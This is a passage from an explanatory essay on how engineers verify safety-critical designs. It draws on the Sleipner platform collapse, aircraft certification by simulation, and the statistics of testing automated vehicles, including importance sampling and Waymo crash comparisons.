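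The program ran without warnings because the elements in the mesh were not irregular enough to exceed its internal limits. According to the team's handbook, results were generally good for distortions of up to 45°, so a modern tool that checked the mesh against that handbook would also have passed it.

### How the error reached the drawings

The contractor, Norwegian Contractors, sent its results to the engineering firm Dr. techn. Olav Olsen largely as data files, with only a selection of details plotted in the printed report. Other software then calculated where the concrete needed steel. It checked several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and selected the critical locations for engineers to check by hand. It did not select the ends of the tricell walls, because the computed shear was too low and the software overestimated the strength, so the engineers checked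 other places.

The drawings left out steel for the same reason. Stirrups, the bars that tie the two faces of a wall together and help it resist shear, stopped just below the place where the tricell wall failed. The engineers had discussed putting a minimum amount of steel at every level, whatever the analysis showed, but decided against it because it would add cost and weight and they trusted the results.

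A steel bar about a metre long, anchored by plates welded to its ends, ran across each tricell corner. These bars were too short, and the wall cracked around their ends. Collins and colleagues estimate that the wall could have withstood about another 20 metres of water if the stirrups had continued higher or the bars had been about half a metre longer. Either change would have got the base through the test, but the wall would still have failed at about 85 metres, well short of the intended 105.

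The reviewers came close to finding the problem. Veritec, the outside reviewer, was concerned about irregular elements, mainly long, narrow ones. Two consultants then reviewed every skewed element in the model. The team discussed the consultants' proposals for reducing the distortion in places such as the domes on top of the cells, but kept the skewed elements in the tricells. Similar elements had already passed review on an earlier platform. Veritec's contract covered only the documents that Statoil selected, and Statoil had cut its own staff's quality assurance hours to save money.

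SINTEF concluded in its quality assurance report, which Wackers quotes, that the companies' procedures should have detected the errors. Wackers objects to the word "error", arguing that each decision met the standards of the people making it and only looked like a mistake after the platform sank. His argument is fairly persuasive for the skewed elements, since no rule prohibited them and experienced people had looked at them, but less so for the shear force. Each end of the wall has to carry half the water load whatever the standards of the day, and anyone who had thought to check that wall could have found the discrepancy in a few minutes.

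### Cheap checks that would catch it

One lesson Ivar Holand (1997) of SINTEF drew from the accident was that commercial software should automatically warn users about the risk of errors. Software can now do much of this.

In **mesh refinement**, the program repeats the analysis with smaller elements to see whether the answer changes. Halving their size in all three directions would turn Sleipner's 23,000 elements into 184,000, which an ordinary workstation today can probably handle in minutes. But one repeat is not always enough. In NAFEMS's simplified wall, one result got worse when the number of elements along each edge went from two to four. Calculating the bending moment at mid-span to within 5% by adding up the stresses took 32 elements along each edge.

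Sharp corners cause a different problem. The theoretical stress there is infinite, so the computed value keeps growing as the elements shrink. In NAFEMS's full tricell model, the shear calculated on either side of the same cut still differed by about 20% on the finest mesh. An automatic check can flag this difference, but an engineer has to decide whether it comes from an idealised corner or a real weakness.

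In an equilibrium check, the program compares the force in the wall with the load it has to balance. This takes almost no extra computation because it needs no second analysis. The forces at the corner points of the elements balance the applied load even on a very coarse mesh, so Sleipner's model could have passed a check that the supports carry the total load. However, the stresses inside the elements, which designers often use to size the steel, do not necessarily balance the load. A useful check would add up the stresses at the end of each tricell wall and compare the result with half the water load on that wall.

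A second analyst can check the force by calculating it in a different way. After the accident, SINTEF did this with other software and got much higher shear forces. Running the same mesh through a second program might repeat the mistake, so the second analyst should build a separate model or work by hand. A hand calculation for a single wall takes minutes. A separate model of the whole base takes much more work but costs little compared with the possible loss. If each model cost a hypothetical $100,000, preventing one $700 million loss in 7,000 platforms would cover the expense.

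The replacement base shows how much engineers could do by hand. Lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million a day, and correcting the software would take time, so the designers went back to the slide-rule methods of the 1970s. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure and the builders had finished most of it.

### Errors these checks would miss

Mesh refinement and equilibrium checks help to establish whether the program has calculated the forces correctly, but not how much force the wall can take. Sleipner's designers used the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which overestimated how much compression helps concrete resist shear. According to Collins and colleagues, by the code's rules the wall would fail at a depth of 120 metres, almost twice the depth at which it actually failed.

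They seem to mean that the code gives this answer even with the correct shear force. If so, a perfect finite-element analysis would have shown a margin of 120 / 70 ≈ 1.7, and the wall would still have passed. Statoil's investigators similarly found that correct forces would not have produced a correct design, because the joint at the tricell corner needed its own detailed analysis. Catching the 47% error might therefore not have saved the platform.

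A second method would have caught the mistake about strength only if it used a better model of concrete, and better models have to come from tests that break real concrete. After the accident, Norwegian Contractors commissioned full-scale trials of eight test sections, which confirmed the cause of the failure, according to Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

The checks also don't cover what happens after a wall cracks. On the earlier Gullfaks platforms, the tricells had closed tops with pipes, so the builders could control the water inside. Sleipner's tricells had a hole half a metre wide in the top instead, which saved the cost of the pipes and valves. Once the wall cracked, the sea could keep flowing in through the hole, and the crew had no way to stop it. Wackers thinks a closed top might have kept the base afloat. The builders knew that tricell corners could crack,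 because it had happened on the Statfjord A platform in the 1970s, but they believed later changes to the shape and reinforcement had solved the problem.

The designers made the replacement structure thicker and improved its tricell corners. The team also ran full-scale tests before each new loading condition. Wackers says cost-cutting would have ruled out such tests before the accident. The new base received its deck on 29 April 1993.

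## Aircraft certification by simulation instead of test

Engineers broke full-scale test sections of Sleipner's concrete only after the platform had sunk. Aircraft makers have to run comparable tests before an airliner carries passengers. They bend wings until they snap, put seats and dummies through crash tests, and fly new aircraft at their limits. These tests are slow, expensive and occasionally fatal, so engineers have long wanted simulation to replace some of them. *Analytic certification of airframes* (Symons and Morris, 1997) reported five years of work towards that goal, but progress since then has been limited. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer et al., 2025), written by researchers at Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center, still describes certification as "fundamentally built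 upon physical testing".

### From material samples to a whole wing

An airliner's structure has to support its *limit load*, the heaviest load expected in service, without harmful permanent bending, and its *ultimate load*, which is 1.5 times the limit load, without breaking. If a wing's limit load is 2.5 times the force of gravity, its ultimate load is 3.75 times.

Engineers gather the evidence in a pyramid of tests. At the bottom, they break large numbers of small material samples to learn how much strength varies. Above that, they test joints and other details, then larger pieces such as a wing panel, then a whole wing, and sometimes a nearly complete airframe. The specimens get more expensive towards the top, so engineers test fewer of them. They also use the results at each level to check the calculations they rely on at the next.

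Most of the evidence for certifying an airframe's structure already comes from calculation. *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that proving a structure by test alone is impractical in most cases. Tests mainly show that the calculations are reliable, so the remaining question is how few tests are enough to validate the analysis.

The law is strict about this. Section 25.307 of the US airworthiness rules (Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of structure*) allows structural analysis only for the kind of structure where "experience has shown this method to be reliable". Anything else needs tests. The FAA's guidance turns this into three categories:

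| Category | Compared with tested designs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different geometry, load paths or materials | Analysis plus new tests up to ultimate load |
| Similar new | Comparable concepts and materials | Analysis plus earlier tests and a few new ones |
| Derivative | Nearly identical, including the stress levels | Analysis plus earlier tests |

Old tests may be enough for a heavier version of an aircraft if its parts are thicker but have the same layout, though designers may need new tests if they change the spacing of the wing's ribs. A branching, bone-like part from an optimiser would probably count as new, even if its finite-element analysis looks good. For complex modern structures, the FAA considers such analysis reliable only when full-scale tests have validated it.

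Small parts are easier to certify because the manufacturer can prove them by test alone, without having to justify an analysis. If a metal part is the only path for a flight load, the manufacturer normally raises the test load by 15% to allow for weaker batches of metal. Pulling a printed bracket apart may well cost less than validating a model of it, but relying on tests alone is much less attractive for a wing.

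The rule depends on somebody judging correctly which designs are similar. Experience with an earlier platform did not save Sleipner.

Handling and performance need flight tests as well. These typically take 12 to 18 months, according to Juan Alonso, an aerospace professor at Stanford, cited in Keith Button's 2022 article for the magazine Aerospace America. They can also be dangerous. In April 2011, a crew was practising take-offs in a Gulfstream G650 business jet with one engine idling when the outer wing stalled a few feet above the runway, and all four people on board died. US accident investigators concluded that Gulfstream had not checked its target take-off speed with a simulation, which could have shown that the speed was too low. Simulation can therefore make flight tests safer even when it does not count towards certification.

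### What a simulation has to show

*Certification by analysis* means using simulation to replace some of the physical tests while keeping the same level of safety. A NASA-sponsored report, Mauery's *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (2021), of which Alonso is a co-author, treats the measurement of uncertainty as one of the technologies that still need development. The most concrete account of what a regulator wants is in the FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), which the FAA last revised in November 2024. A manufacturer has to show four things:

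1. **The code solves its equations correctly.** The manufacturer or its software supplier checks this on the type of computer that will run the analysis.
2. **The numerical error is small.** The manufacturer checks this by mesh refinement, as described for Sleipner, and by shortening the time steps as well.
3. **The results match physical tests.** Adjusting the model until it fits does not count. The FAA calls that calibration and says it gives no confidence about conditions that nobody has tested.
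4. **The new use resembles the tested one.**

Software can do much of the work for the first two. The third needs a physical specimen, and the fourth needs engineering judgement.

The last two requirements are in tension. A simulation replaces a test only when it predicts something untested, so the manufacturer always has to extrapolate somewhat. Bekemeyer and colleagues list 21 sources of uncertainty for one example, an antenna cover on top of an airliner. One source arises when engineers measure a model's error for air flowing over a simple bump and then apply that error to a bump on an aircraft. The list leaves out rare events such as bird strikes, which engineers usually cover with safety factors or physical tests. This is a large omission for an antenna cover, because a bird strike often determines how strong the cover has to be.

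It is also unclear how accurate a simulation has to be. Alonso says it should only have to be as good as a flight test, which seems fair. But Bekemeyer and colleagues point out that nobody has quantified many of the uncertainties in the existing process. The argument for that process is that aircraft certified this way have been safe for decades. Manufacturers and regulators have not yet agreed how much confidence in a simulation is needed to provide the same safety.

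### Crash tests for aircraft seats

Seats are the best-documented case of a regulator accepting simulation. In 1986, when the FAA proposed its crash rule for seats in small aircraft, it said there was too little data to accept calculations in place of tests, but it worded the rule so that it could accept them later. In 2003, it published guidance on how to use calculations in place of tests.

The manufacturer first has to crash-test a baseline seat, usually the most critical member of a family of similar seats. It then builds a computer model of the seat and dummy and compares the model with those tests. The critical peak loads on the belts and floor and the bending of critical parts have to match to within 10%, unless the FAA has agreed to other tolerances in advance. If the model passes, the manufacturer can use it instead of crash tests for many variants of the seat.

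One of the main results is the head injury criterion, or HIC, which has to stay below 1,000:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here a is the average acceleration of the dummy's head, in multiples of gravity, between the times t₁ and t₂ in seconds. The analyst chooses the interval that gives the highest result. Because of the exponent, accelerations that are 10% too high raise the HIC by about 27%. The model has to match the tested HIC to within 100 units. At a HIC of 850, the model's average acceleration must be accurate to within about 5%, provided the interval is correct.

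Even a physical test doesn't give an exact answer, since repeated tests of the same seat can differ by 200 units either way. The FAA treats this 400-unit spread as six standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 67 units. To be 95% confident that the true value is under 1,000, the result has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations lower:

1,000 − 1.645 × 67 ≈ 890

The FAA therefore recommends an HIC limit of 890 for simulated results, while a physical test can pass with 990 because its limit is 1,000. In effect, the manufacturer accepts a limit 110 units lower to avoid a test.

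This margin covers the scatter between tests but not necessarily the model's error. For the Hybrid II dummy, the manufacturer must also subtract any amount by which the model underestimated the baseline test, but this isn't required for the FAA Hybrid III. Suppose a Hybrid III model gave 800 when the test gave 850, and it underestimates a variant by the same 50 units. If it scores the variant at 890, the expected value is 940. On the FAA's assumptions about scatter, the chance of the true value exceeding 1,000 then rises from 5% to about 18%. This directly raises q, the chance that an accepted design is unsafe, although it affects only people whose aircraft crashes.

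Alonso would like far more confidence for a critical structure such as a wing. Button puts the figure at 99.9999% or higher. With the same bell curve, requiring 99.9999% confidence for the seat would reduce its limit from 890 to about 680. Very few manufacturers could afford enough crash tests to check whether the bell curve is accurate for such rare outcomes.

The rules on strength matter particularly for optimisation. Engineers define a part's *margin of safety* as its strength divided by its load, minus one, so a part exactly as strong as necessary has a margin of zero. If a critical part of the baseline seat has a margin of 0.4, a variant approved by simulation can reduce it to no lower than 0.3. An optimiser might trim it to 0.05, which would still satisfy the basic strength rule, but the manufacturer would normally have to crash-test the part. This limit is a sensible defence against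 the loss of margin discussed for the floating wind turbine.

The FAA also restricts the use of the model in ways that have little to do with margins:

- A test of a seat with four legs cannot validate a model of one with three.
- A model validated for a forward crash cannot predict a vertical one.
- Significant changes to the materials or working of the floor attachment require new crash tests.
- A new version of the software requires the manufacturer to validate the model again.
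- If nothing broke in the baseline tests, there is little reason to trust the model's predictions of how things break.

The leg example suggests that software cannot establish the validated range just by comparing dimensions. A three-legged seat could have the same height, width, weight and material as the tested seat, but its loads would reach the floor by a different route.

### Airflow near the stall

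A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and the flow separates from its surface. The maximum lift before a stall determines how slowly an aircraft can fly and how much runway it needs. Lift is proportional to the square of the speed, so if a simulation overestimates the maximum lift by 10%, the aircraft's true minimum speed is about 5% higher than predicted. If the aircraft accelerates steadily, it needs about 10% more runway to reach that speed.

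The most common kind of simulation, RANS, computes an average flow and estimates the effect of turbulent eddies. This works well in cruise, but Alonso says that near the stall its prediction of maximum lift differs by 10% to 15% from that of large-eddy simulation, which computes the larger eddies directly. He considers large-eddy simulation more accurate.

*Thoughts on the 4th High Lift Prediction Workshop* (2022), by Tecplot, which sells software for visualising simulations, says that the most common version of RANS predicts too much separation on the outer wing. This would usually make the predicted lift too low, which errs on the safe side, but it also gives the wrong tilting force. Designers want the nose to drop in a stall so that the aircraft picks up speed and recovers. The tips of a swept wing are further back than its roots, so losing lift at the tips pushes the nose up. A simulation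 that puts the separation in the wrong place can therefore wrongly predict whether the aircraft will recover by itself.

In the High Lift Prediction Workshops, teams around the world simulate the same wing with its flaps out and compare their answers. In the fourth workshop, 44 participants submitted 184 sets of results. Nearly all the participants passed a test of whether they had programmed a standard turbulence model correctly, yet the RANS results still varied widely near the stall. So the teams could meet the first requirement in the list above and still have trouble with the third.

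In the workshop before that, some RANS simulations matched the measured maximum lift only by luck. Matching one number is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate. Errors that cancel out for one wing may add up for the next, and an engineer couldn't tell this from the total lift. Comparing simulated and measured pressure at many points on the wing is a much better test.

The fifth AIAA High Lift Prediction Workshop, in 2024, returned to a simpler problem. Its first test case was a plain wing and body near maximum lift, with no experimental data (*HLPW5 Overall Summary*, 2024). The aim was to see whether different programs would agree and whether their answers would converge as the mesh got finer. NASA has also made predicting maximum lift a research goal. An independent panel reviewed the progress in May 2025, but its evaluation is not public.

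More computing power would help here, as it could not have with Sleipner's concrete code, because a simulation that computes more of the eddies has to assume less about them. In 2022, a RANS simulation of a whole aircraft in cruise took two to four hours on 500 processor cores, or 1,000 to 2,000 core-hours. A large-eddy simulation took about ten times as long. Simulating an extreme manoeuvre in a reasonable time needed 10,000 to 100,000 cores. If a reasonable time is a day and a core-hour costs a hypothetical 5 cents, one run costs $12,000 to $120,000. Alonso expected large-eddy simulation to become as cheap as RANS within five to ten years. Engineers would still have to compare it with real stalls, but they might need fewer stall tests.

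### Antenna covers and machine-learned simulators

Regulators accept simulation most readily for modifications to aircraft they have already certified. They have accepted it for large antenna installations since the early 2000s. *Applicability of a Framework for Estimating Performance and Associated Uncertainty*, a paper in NASA's archive, calls certification by analysis especially cost-effective for modifications.

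A draft change to the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes*, written after September 2025, describes how simulation could replace some flight tests for vibration at very high speed. These tests normally require pilots to dive the aircraft beyond its maximum operating speed. For a modification such as an antenna, a validated airflow simulation could make the dive unnecessary, though pilots would still fly up to that speed. Entirely new designs would still need the dive test.

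The draft has a good rule about what counts as validation. Suppose a simulation predicts that the new antenna causes no shock waves or separated flow. Comparing it with a similar antenna that also causes none would prove little, because a program that can't predict a shock wave would pass too. The FAA therefore also wants a comparison with a shape that does cause them. The score for floating wind turbines had no comparable test.

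The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides case by case whether simulation can replace a test. Its rules require manufacturers to use in-flight measurements to validate their methods for calculating loads, unless they can show that the methods are reliable (EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads*). Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at the agency, told Button that the need for tests grows "the further you move away from where you are comfortable with". In 2020, EASA proposed guidance on simulating structures, and Bekemeyer and colleagues still listed it as work in progress in 2025.

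Doeland also worries about the software itself. EASA lacks the staff and expertise to examine every program, so it is somewhat reassured when many companies use the same tool, because someone has probably found the bugs. A program that one company wrote for itself is less reassuring, and the same would apply to a simulator that a company trained on its own data.

*Machine-learned simulators* are trained on thousands of conventional simulations and can then estimate the result for a new shape almost instantly. Their main problem for certification is that their results contain the errors of the conventional simulations as well as new ones. If a conventional simulation can be wrong by 10% and the machine-learned simulator can differ from it by 3%, the total error can reach about 13%. Bekemeyer and colleagues ask anyone who uses a machine-learned simulator in their antenna exercise to report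 the added error and account for it in the final result. Participants are due to present results in January 2027.

The FAA's existing guidance makes it difficult to use a learned simulator as the main evidence for certification. For seats, the FAA will not accept a model validated against another validated model, so a learned simulator that perfectly matched a trusted simulation would not qualify on that basis. The draft on vibration says that an applicant generally needs a program that solves the full equations of airflow. Both documents let a manufacturer propose other methods, and a learned simulator that had passed its own comparison with physical tests might eventually qualify. Alonso, speaking in 2022, preferred to use machine learning to improve the uncertain parts of conventional simulations rather than to replace the simulations.

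Fast simulators are probably more promising for deciding what to test. Under the draft on vibration, the detailed analysis has to cover only the critical flight conditions, and the applicant has to explain how it found them. A fast simulator could search thousands of combinations of speed, height and angle for the worst cases, which a slower program or a test pilot could then check. The simulator's errors would then matter less, as long as it did not miss the worst case.

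### When a design leaves the validated range

The savings people quote for certification by analysis tend to be projections, and measured savings are hard to find, even for seats. Rob Gregg, then Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial aircraft, told Button that simulation could eventually replace half the conditions that a manufacturer has to test in flight. That would not necessarily halve the cost, because the company would still need the test aircraft, the instruments and the crew.

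Simulation saves money only if a manufacturer has enough design variants to recover the cost of validating the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that crash-testing one variant of a seat costs $40,000, simulating it costs $10,000, and validating the model costs $300,000 on top of the baseline tests. Each simulation saves $30,000, so the manufacturer breaks even after ten variants.

Now suppose a design tool that explores more widely leaves the validated range after every five variants, and the manufacturer revalidates the model each time. Five variants then cost $350,000 by simulation and $200,000 by crash test. The manufacturer should go back to testing, even though each simulation costs a quarter as much as a test. Even if the simulations were free, validation would still cost $300,000.

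Generative tools are likely to run into this often, because an optimiser won't keep its designs near the old tests unless it is constrained to. The designer can make the validated range a constraint, but would lose some of the weight saving. The tool's results can also help the manufacturer decide where to extend the range. If 700 of its best 1,000 seats use the same unfamiliar joint, the manufacturer could build and break a few dozen copies of that joint and add it to the model. The first complete seat would still need a full crash test, but the cost of validating the joint could be spread over all 700 designs.

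## Automated vehicles and the amount of testing that rare failures require

An automated car can drive ten million miles without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the average human driver. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A car with three times that rate would have about a 72% chance of driving ten million miles without a death.

Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, but they don't know beforehand which combination of traffic, light and road conditions will cause a driving program to fail. They can instead drive the car, count the failures, and work out how strong a safety claim the count supports.

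### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of a failure in every mile, whatever happens in the other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − F)^n ≈ e^(−Fn)

A car that fails at an average rate of F per mile has about a 5% chance of driving n miles without a failure when Fn = 3. At any rate above 3/n, the chance is lower than 5%, so n failure-free miles support a failure rate of at most 3/n with 95% confidence. By the same rule, a thousand successful pulls on the window cleaner's bracket show only that it fails in at most about 3 pulls per 1,000.

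In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to the death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The result is 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The table gives their results for more frequent events and harder questions.

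| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that the car beats human drivers, if its rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

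The mileage in the last row depends heavily on how much safer the car is. If the car causes only 5% fewer deaths, the mileage rises from 11 billion to 215 billion. But if it causes 80% fewer, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of passing a test that allows two deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars, which was reasonable when Google's 55 test cars had covered 1.3 million miles.

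The formula also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. Even 275 million miles on dry roads in Phoenix would provide very little evidence of how safely the car drives in snow.

### One failure in a billion hours

Software that controls an aircraft has to meet a much stricter requirement. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, it would have to run for three billion hours without failing, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 34 years for 10,000 of them. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met that target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

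The two NASA researchers assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. Today, a million rented processors could run three billion hours of software in about four months. At a hypothetical 5 cents per processor-hour, this would cost $150 million, so the computing required no longer rules out such a test. However, the test also needs inputs that occur as often as they would in flight or in traffic, and a way to judge whether each of the program's answers is right. Adding processors would not correct a simulator that gets the rare inputs wrong.

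Engineers have also tried having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on the answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

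Testing cannot easily confirm that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. A tester who took this as proof of independence would claim about 3 joint failures per 100 million hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

An AI system may well write safer software than people do, but demonstrating a given failure rate takes the same number of test hours whoever or whatever wrote the software. Generating many designs can also make a clean record less convincing. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 control programs that all fail slightly too often, and each one goes through a test long enough to give 95% confidence. Nearly 50 will pass by luck. A team that keeps only those will have unsafe programs with perfect records, and can discover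 this only by testing them again.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". A stronger claim needs another kind of evidence.

### Counting crashes and using earlier evidence

The simplest way to need fewer miles is to count something more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, proposes counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from becoming fatal whether a person or a computer is driving. He reads from RAND's graph that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

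This works if automated cars have about as many crashes per death as human drivers do. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, according to RAND's figures. An automated car that crashed half as often as human drivers, but whose crashes were three times as likely to kill, would easily pass Bishop's test and cause 50% more deaths than they do.

Engineers can also use what they knew before the car drove anywhere. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety specialists, describes research that does this, on the grounds that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first. In an invented example, engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate equals the human rate, and think that it is otherwise ten times as high. After about 7.6 million miles without a death, they can be 95% sure that it equals the human rate. If the bad possibility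 is only twice the human rate, they need about 69 million miles, because a slightly dangerous car is harder to tell from a safe one. If they were also only 50% sure at the start, they need 270 million miles, which is close to RAND's figure.

Good evidence from design reviews, component tests and proofs can replace a lot of test driving, but someone has to justify the 90%. An overconfident team would also reach 95% after 7.6 million miles, but it would be wrong more often than it thinks.

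### Simulating danger more often than it occurs

A simulator can stage dangerous situations far more often than they happen on the road and then weight the results to correct for the difference. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on 1 trip in 10,000. The automated car crashes on 1 in 100 of those trips and never crashes otherwise, so it crashes once in a million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes.

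Now let the simulator stage a cut-in on every second trip. Out of 10,000 trips, 5,000 include a cut-in and about 50 end in a crash. Cut-ins are now 5,000 times too common, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

50 × (1/5,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million

The simulator produces the same answer with 1/5,000 as many trips. In general, each simulated trip x has the weight P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test.

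Choosing which events to make more common in testing is harder when many cars are moving at once and almost every moment is uneventful. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to make this choice. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. To focus the training on the moments that mattered, they discarded those when a crash was very unlikely, which removed over 99.7% of the time steps in most of their highway experiments.

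During a test, the simulated cars normally behave like cars in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network sets the probability that the most threatening car will make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The program uses this probability to calculate the weight of each run.

In the basic test, a simulated automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and once in about 310 runs in the hostile traffic. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary runs or an average of 91,000 hostile ones, which is 2,100 times fewer. After weighting, the two estimates agreed. The agreement is convincing because Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary simulations for comparison. For 25-kilometre trips, testing in hostile traffic was about 940 times faster.

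The claim that testing can be 100,000 times faster comes from physical tracks in Michigan, where a real Lincoln drove among simulated cars. The estimate took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach the precision that ordinary testing would reach after 25 million and 21 million. The figures for ordinary testing must be calculations, since nobody could drive a car around a track that many times.

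A follow-up paper, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), extends the technique to adaptive test environments. The simulations at Mcity, one of the two tracks, also depend on real traffic data. The data come from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit, with more to follow, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* from CCAT, the transport research centre that helped fund the 2023 study.

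### Events the simulator leaves out

All these speed-ups are relative to ordinary testing in the same simulated traffic. If cut-ins are twice as common on real roads as in the simulator, the estimated number of cut-in crashes will be half the true number, however many runs the team adds. The simulator must be validated against real-world data, just as an aircraft maker's must, and that data is scarcest for the rarest events.

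Feng and colleagues also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They left out weather and similar surroundings, road signs and rules, temporary changes to the road, and digital information, though they say the method could be extended to these with enough data. They call what they tested "behavioral competency", meaning how the car behaves in traffic. Because the other cars on the track were virtual, the tests could not show whether the Lincoln's cameras would have detected a real one against a low sun.

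Simulated testing cannot reveal crashes caused by events that the simulator leaves out. To continue the invented example, suppose a mattress falls from a lorry on 1 trip in 100,000 and the automated car hits it one time in five. This adds two crashes per million trips, bringing the true rate to three per million. If the simulator contains no mattresses, both ordinary and accelerated testing will converge on one per million, and more runs will narrow the error bars without correcting the estimate.

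The weighted estimate is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero for every situation that can occur and cause a crash. Even this may not be enough in practice. Suppose a failure occurs in one run in a million, and the network does not classify the situation as dangerous and so leaves it at its natural frequency. There is about a 91% chance that the failure will not occur in 91,000 runs. The average over many repeated tests would still be right, but a team that runs the test once will probably get an estimate that is too low and looks precise.

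### Waymo's record on the road

The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in RAND's table. At the 2013 national death rate, that distance would involve about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorways and motorcycles.

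Waymo's own comparison with human drivers groups deaths with serious injuries. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| With any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| With any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

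Three is a small number, so the estimate is imprecise. If the human figure is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from about 85% to 99%, and even the low end is a very large improvement.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that US regulators require, and human drivers' crashes from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

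Some other choices in the comparison are harder to check. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report says so, and classifies the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Counting three such cases as serious would double Waymo's count, though it would still be about 90% below the human one. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison shows how Waymo's cars differ from today's traffic. The result may be quite different against a sober driver in a new car.

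Bishop's proposal assumes that a constant proportion of injury crashes are serious. By these figures, the proportion is 1 in 18 for human drivers and 1 in 61 for Waymo, so it has changed, but in the safe direction.

Waymo's researchers developed these methods and published them in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Collision Repair Mag reports that the driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report, while human drivers had 900,509 in 222 billion miles. The driverless rate was therefore 68% lower, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06. IIHS has some connection to Waymo, whose website quotes the institute's chief research officer in a section on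 research partners.

The institute's main difficulty was that Waymo reports even tiny scrapes, while people often don't report larger crashes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a "reasonable person" would have called the police. They excluded 78% of the incidents as too minor. Even if they had wrongly excluded 64 driverless Waymo crashes, Waymo's crash rate would still be 37% below the human rate. The method is probably somewhat unfair to Waymo, because it compares Waymo crashes that a person should have reported with human crashes that people did report.

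The results vary widely by city. IIHS reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. The rate in Austin was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, so this probably reflects two or three crashes. The overall human rate is total crashes divided by total miles, so if Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in some cities than human drivers did, part of the overall 68% reduction comes from the mix of cities.

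The two analyses found similar reductions in injuries. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) puts the institute's figure at 81%, compared with Waymo's 82%. Smart Cities Dive reports that the institute also found Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The smaller reduction makes sense, since Waymo's software has limited influence over the driver behind.

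The study identified 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate crash rates for these Waymo competitors because neither had published enough mileage data. Publishing the mileage would cost the companies very little. According to CBT News, the institute warned that current reporting rules are inadequate for monitoring driverless cars on a large scale.

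### When the car changes

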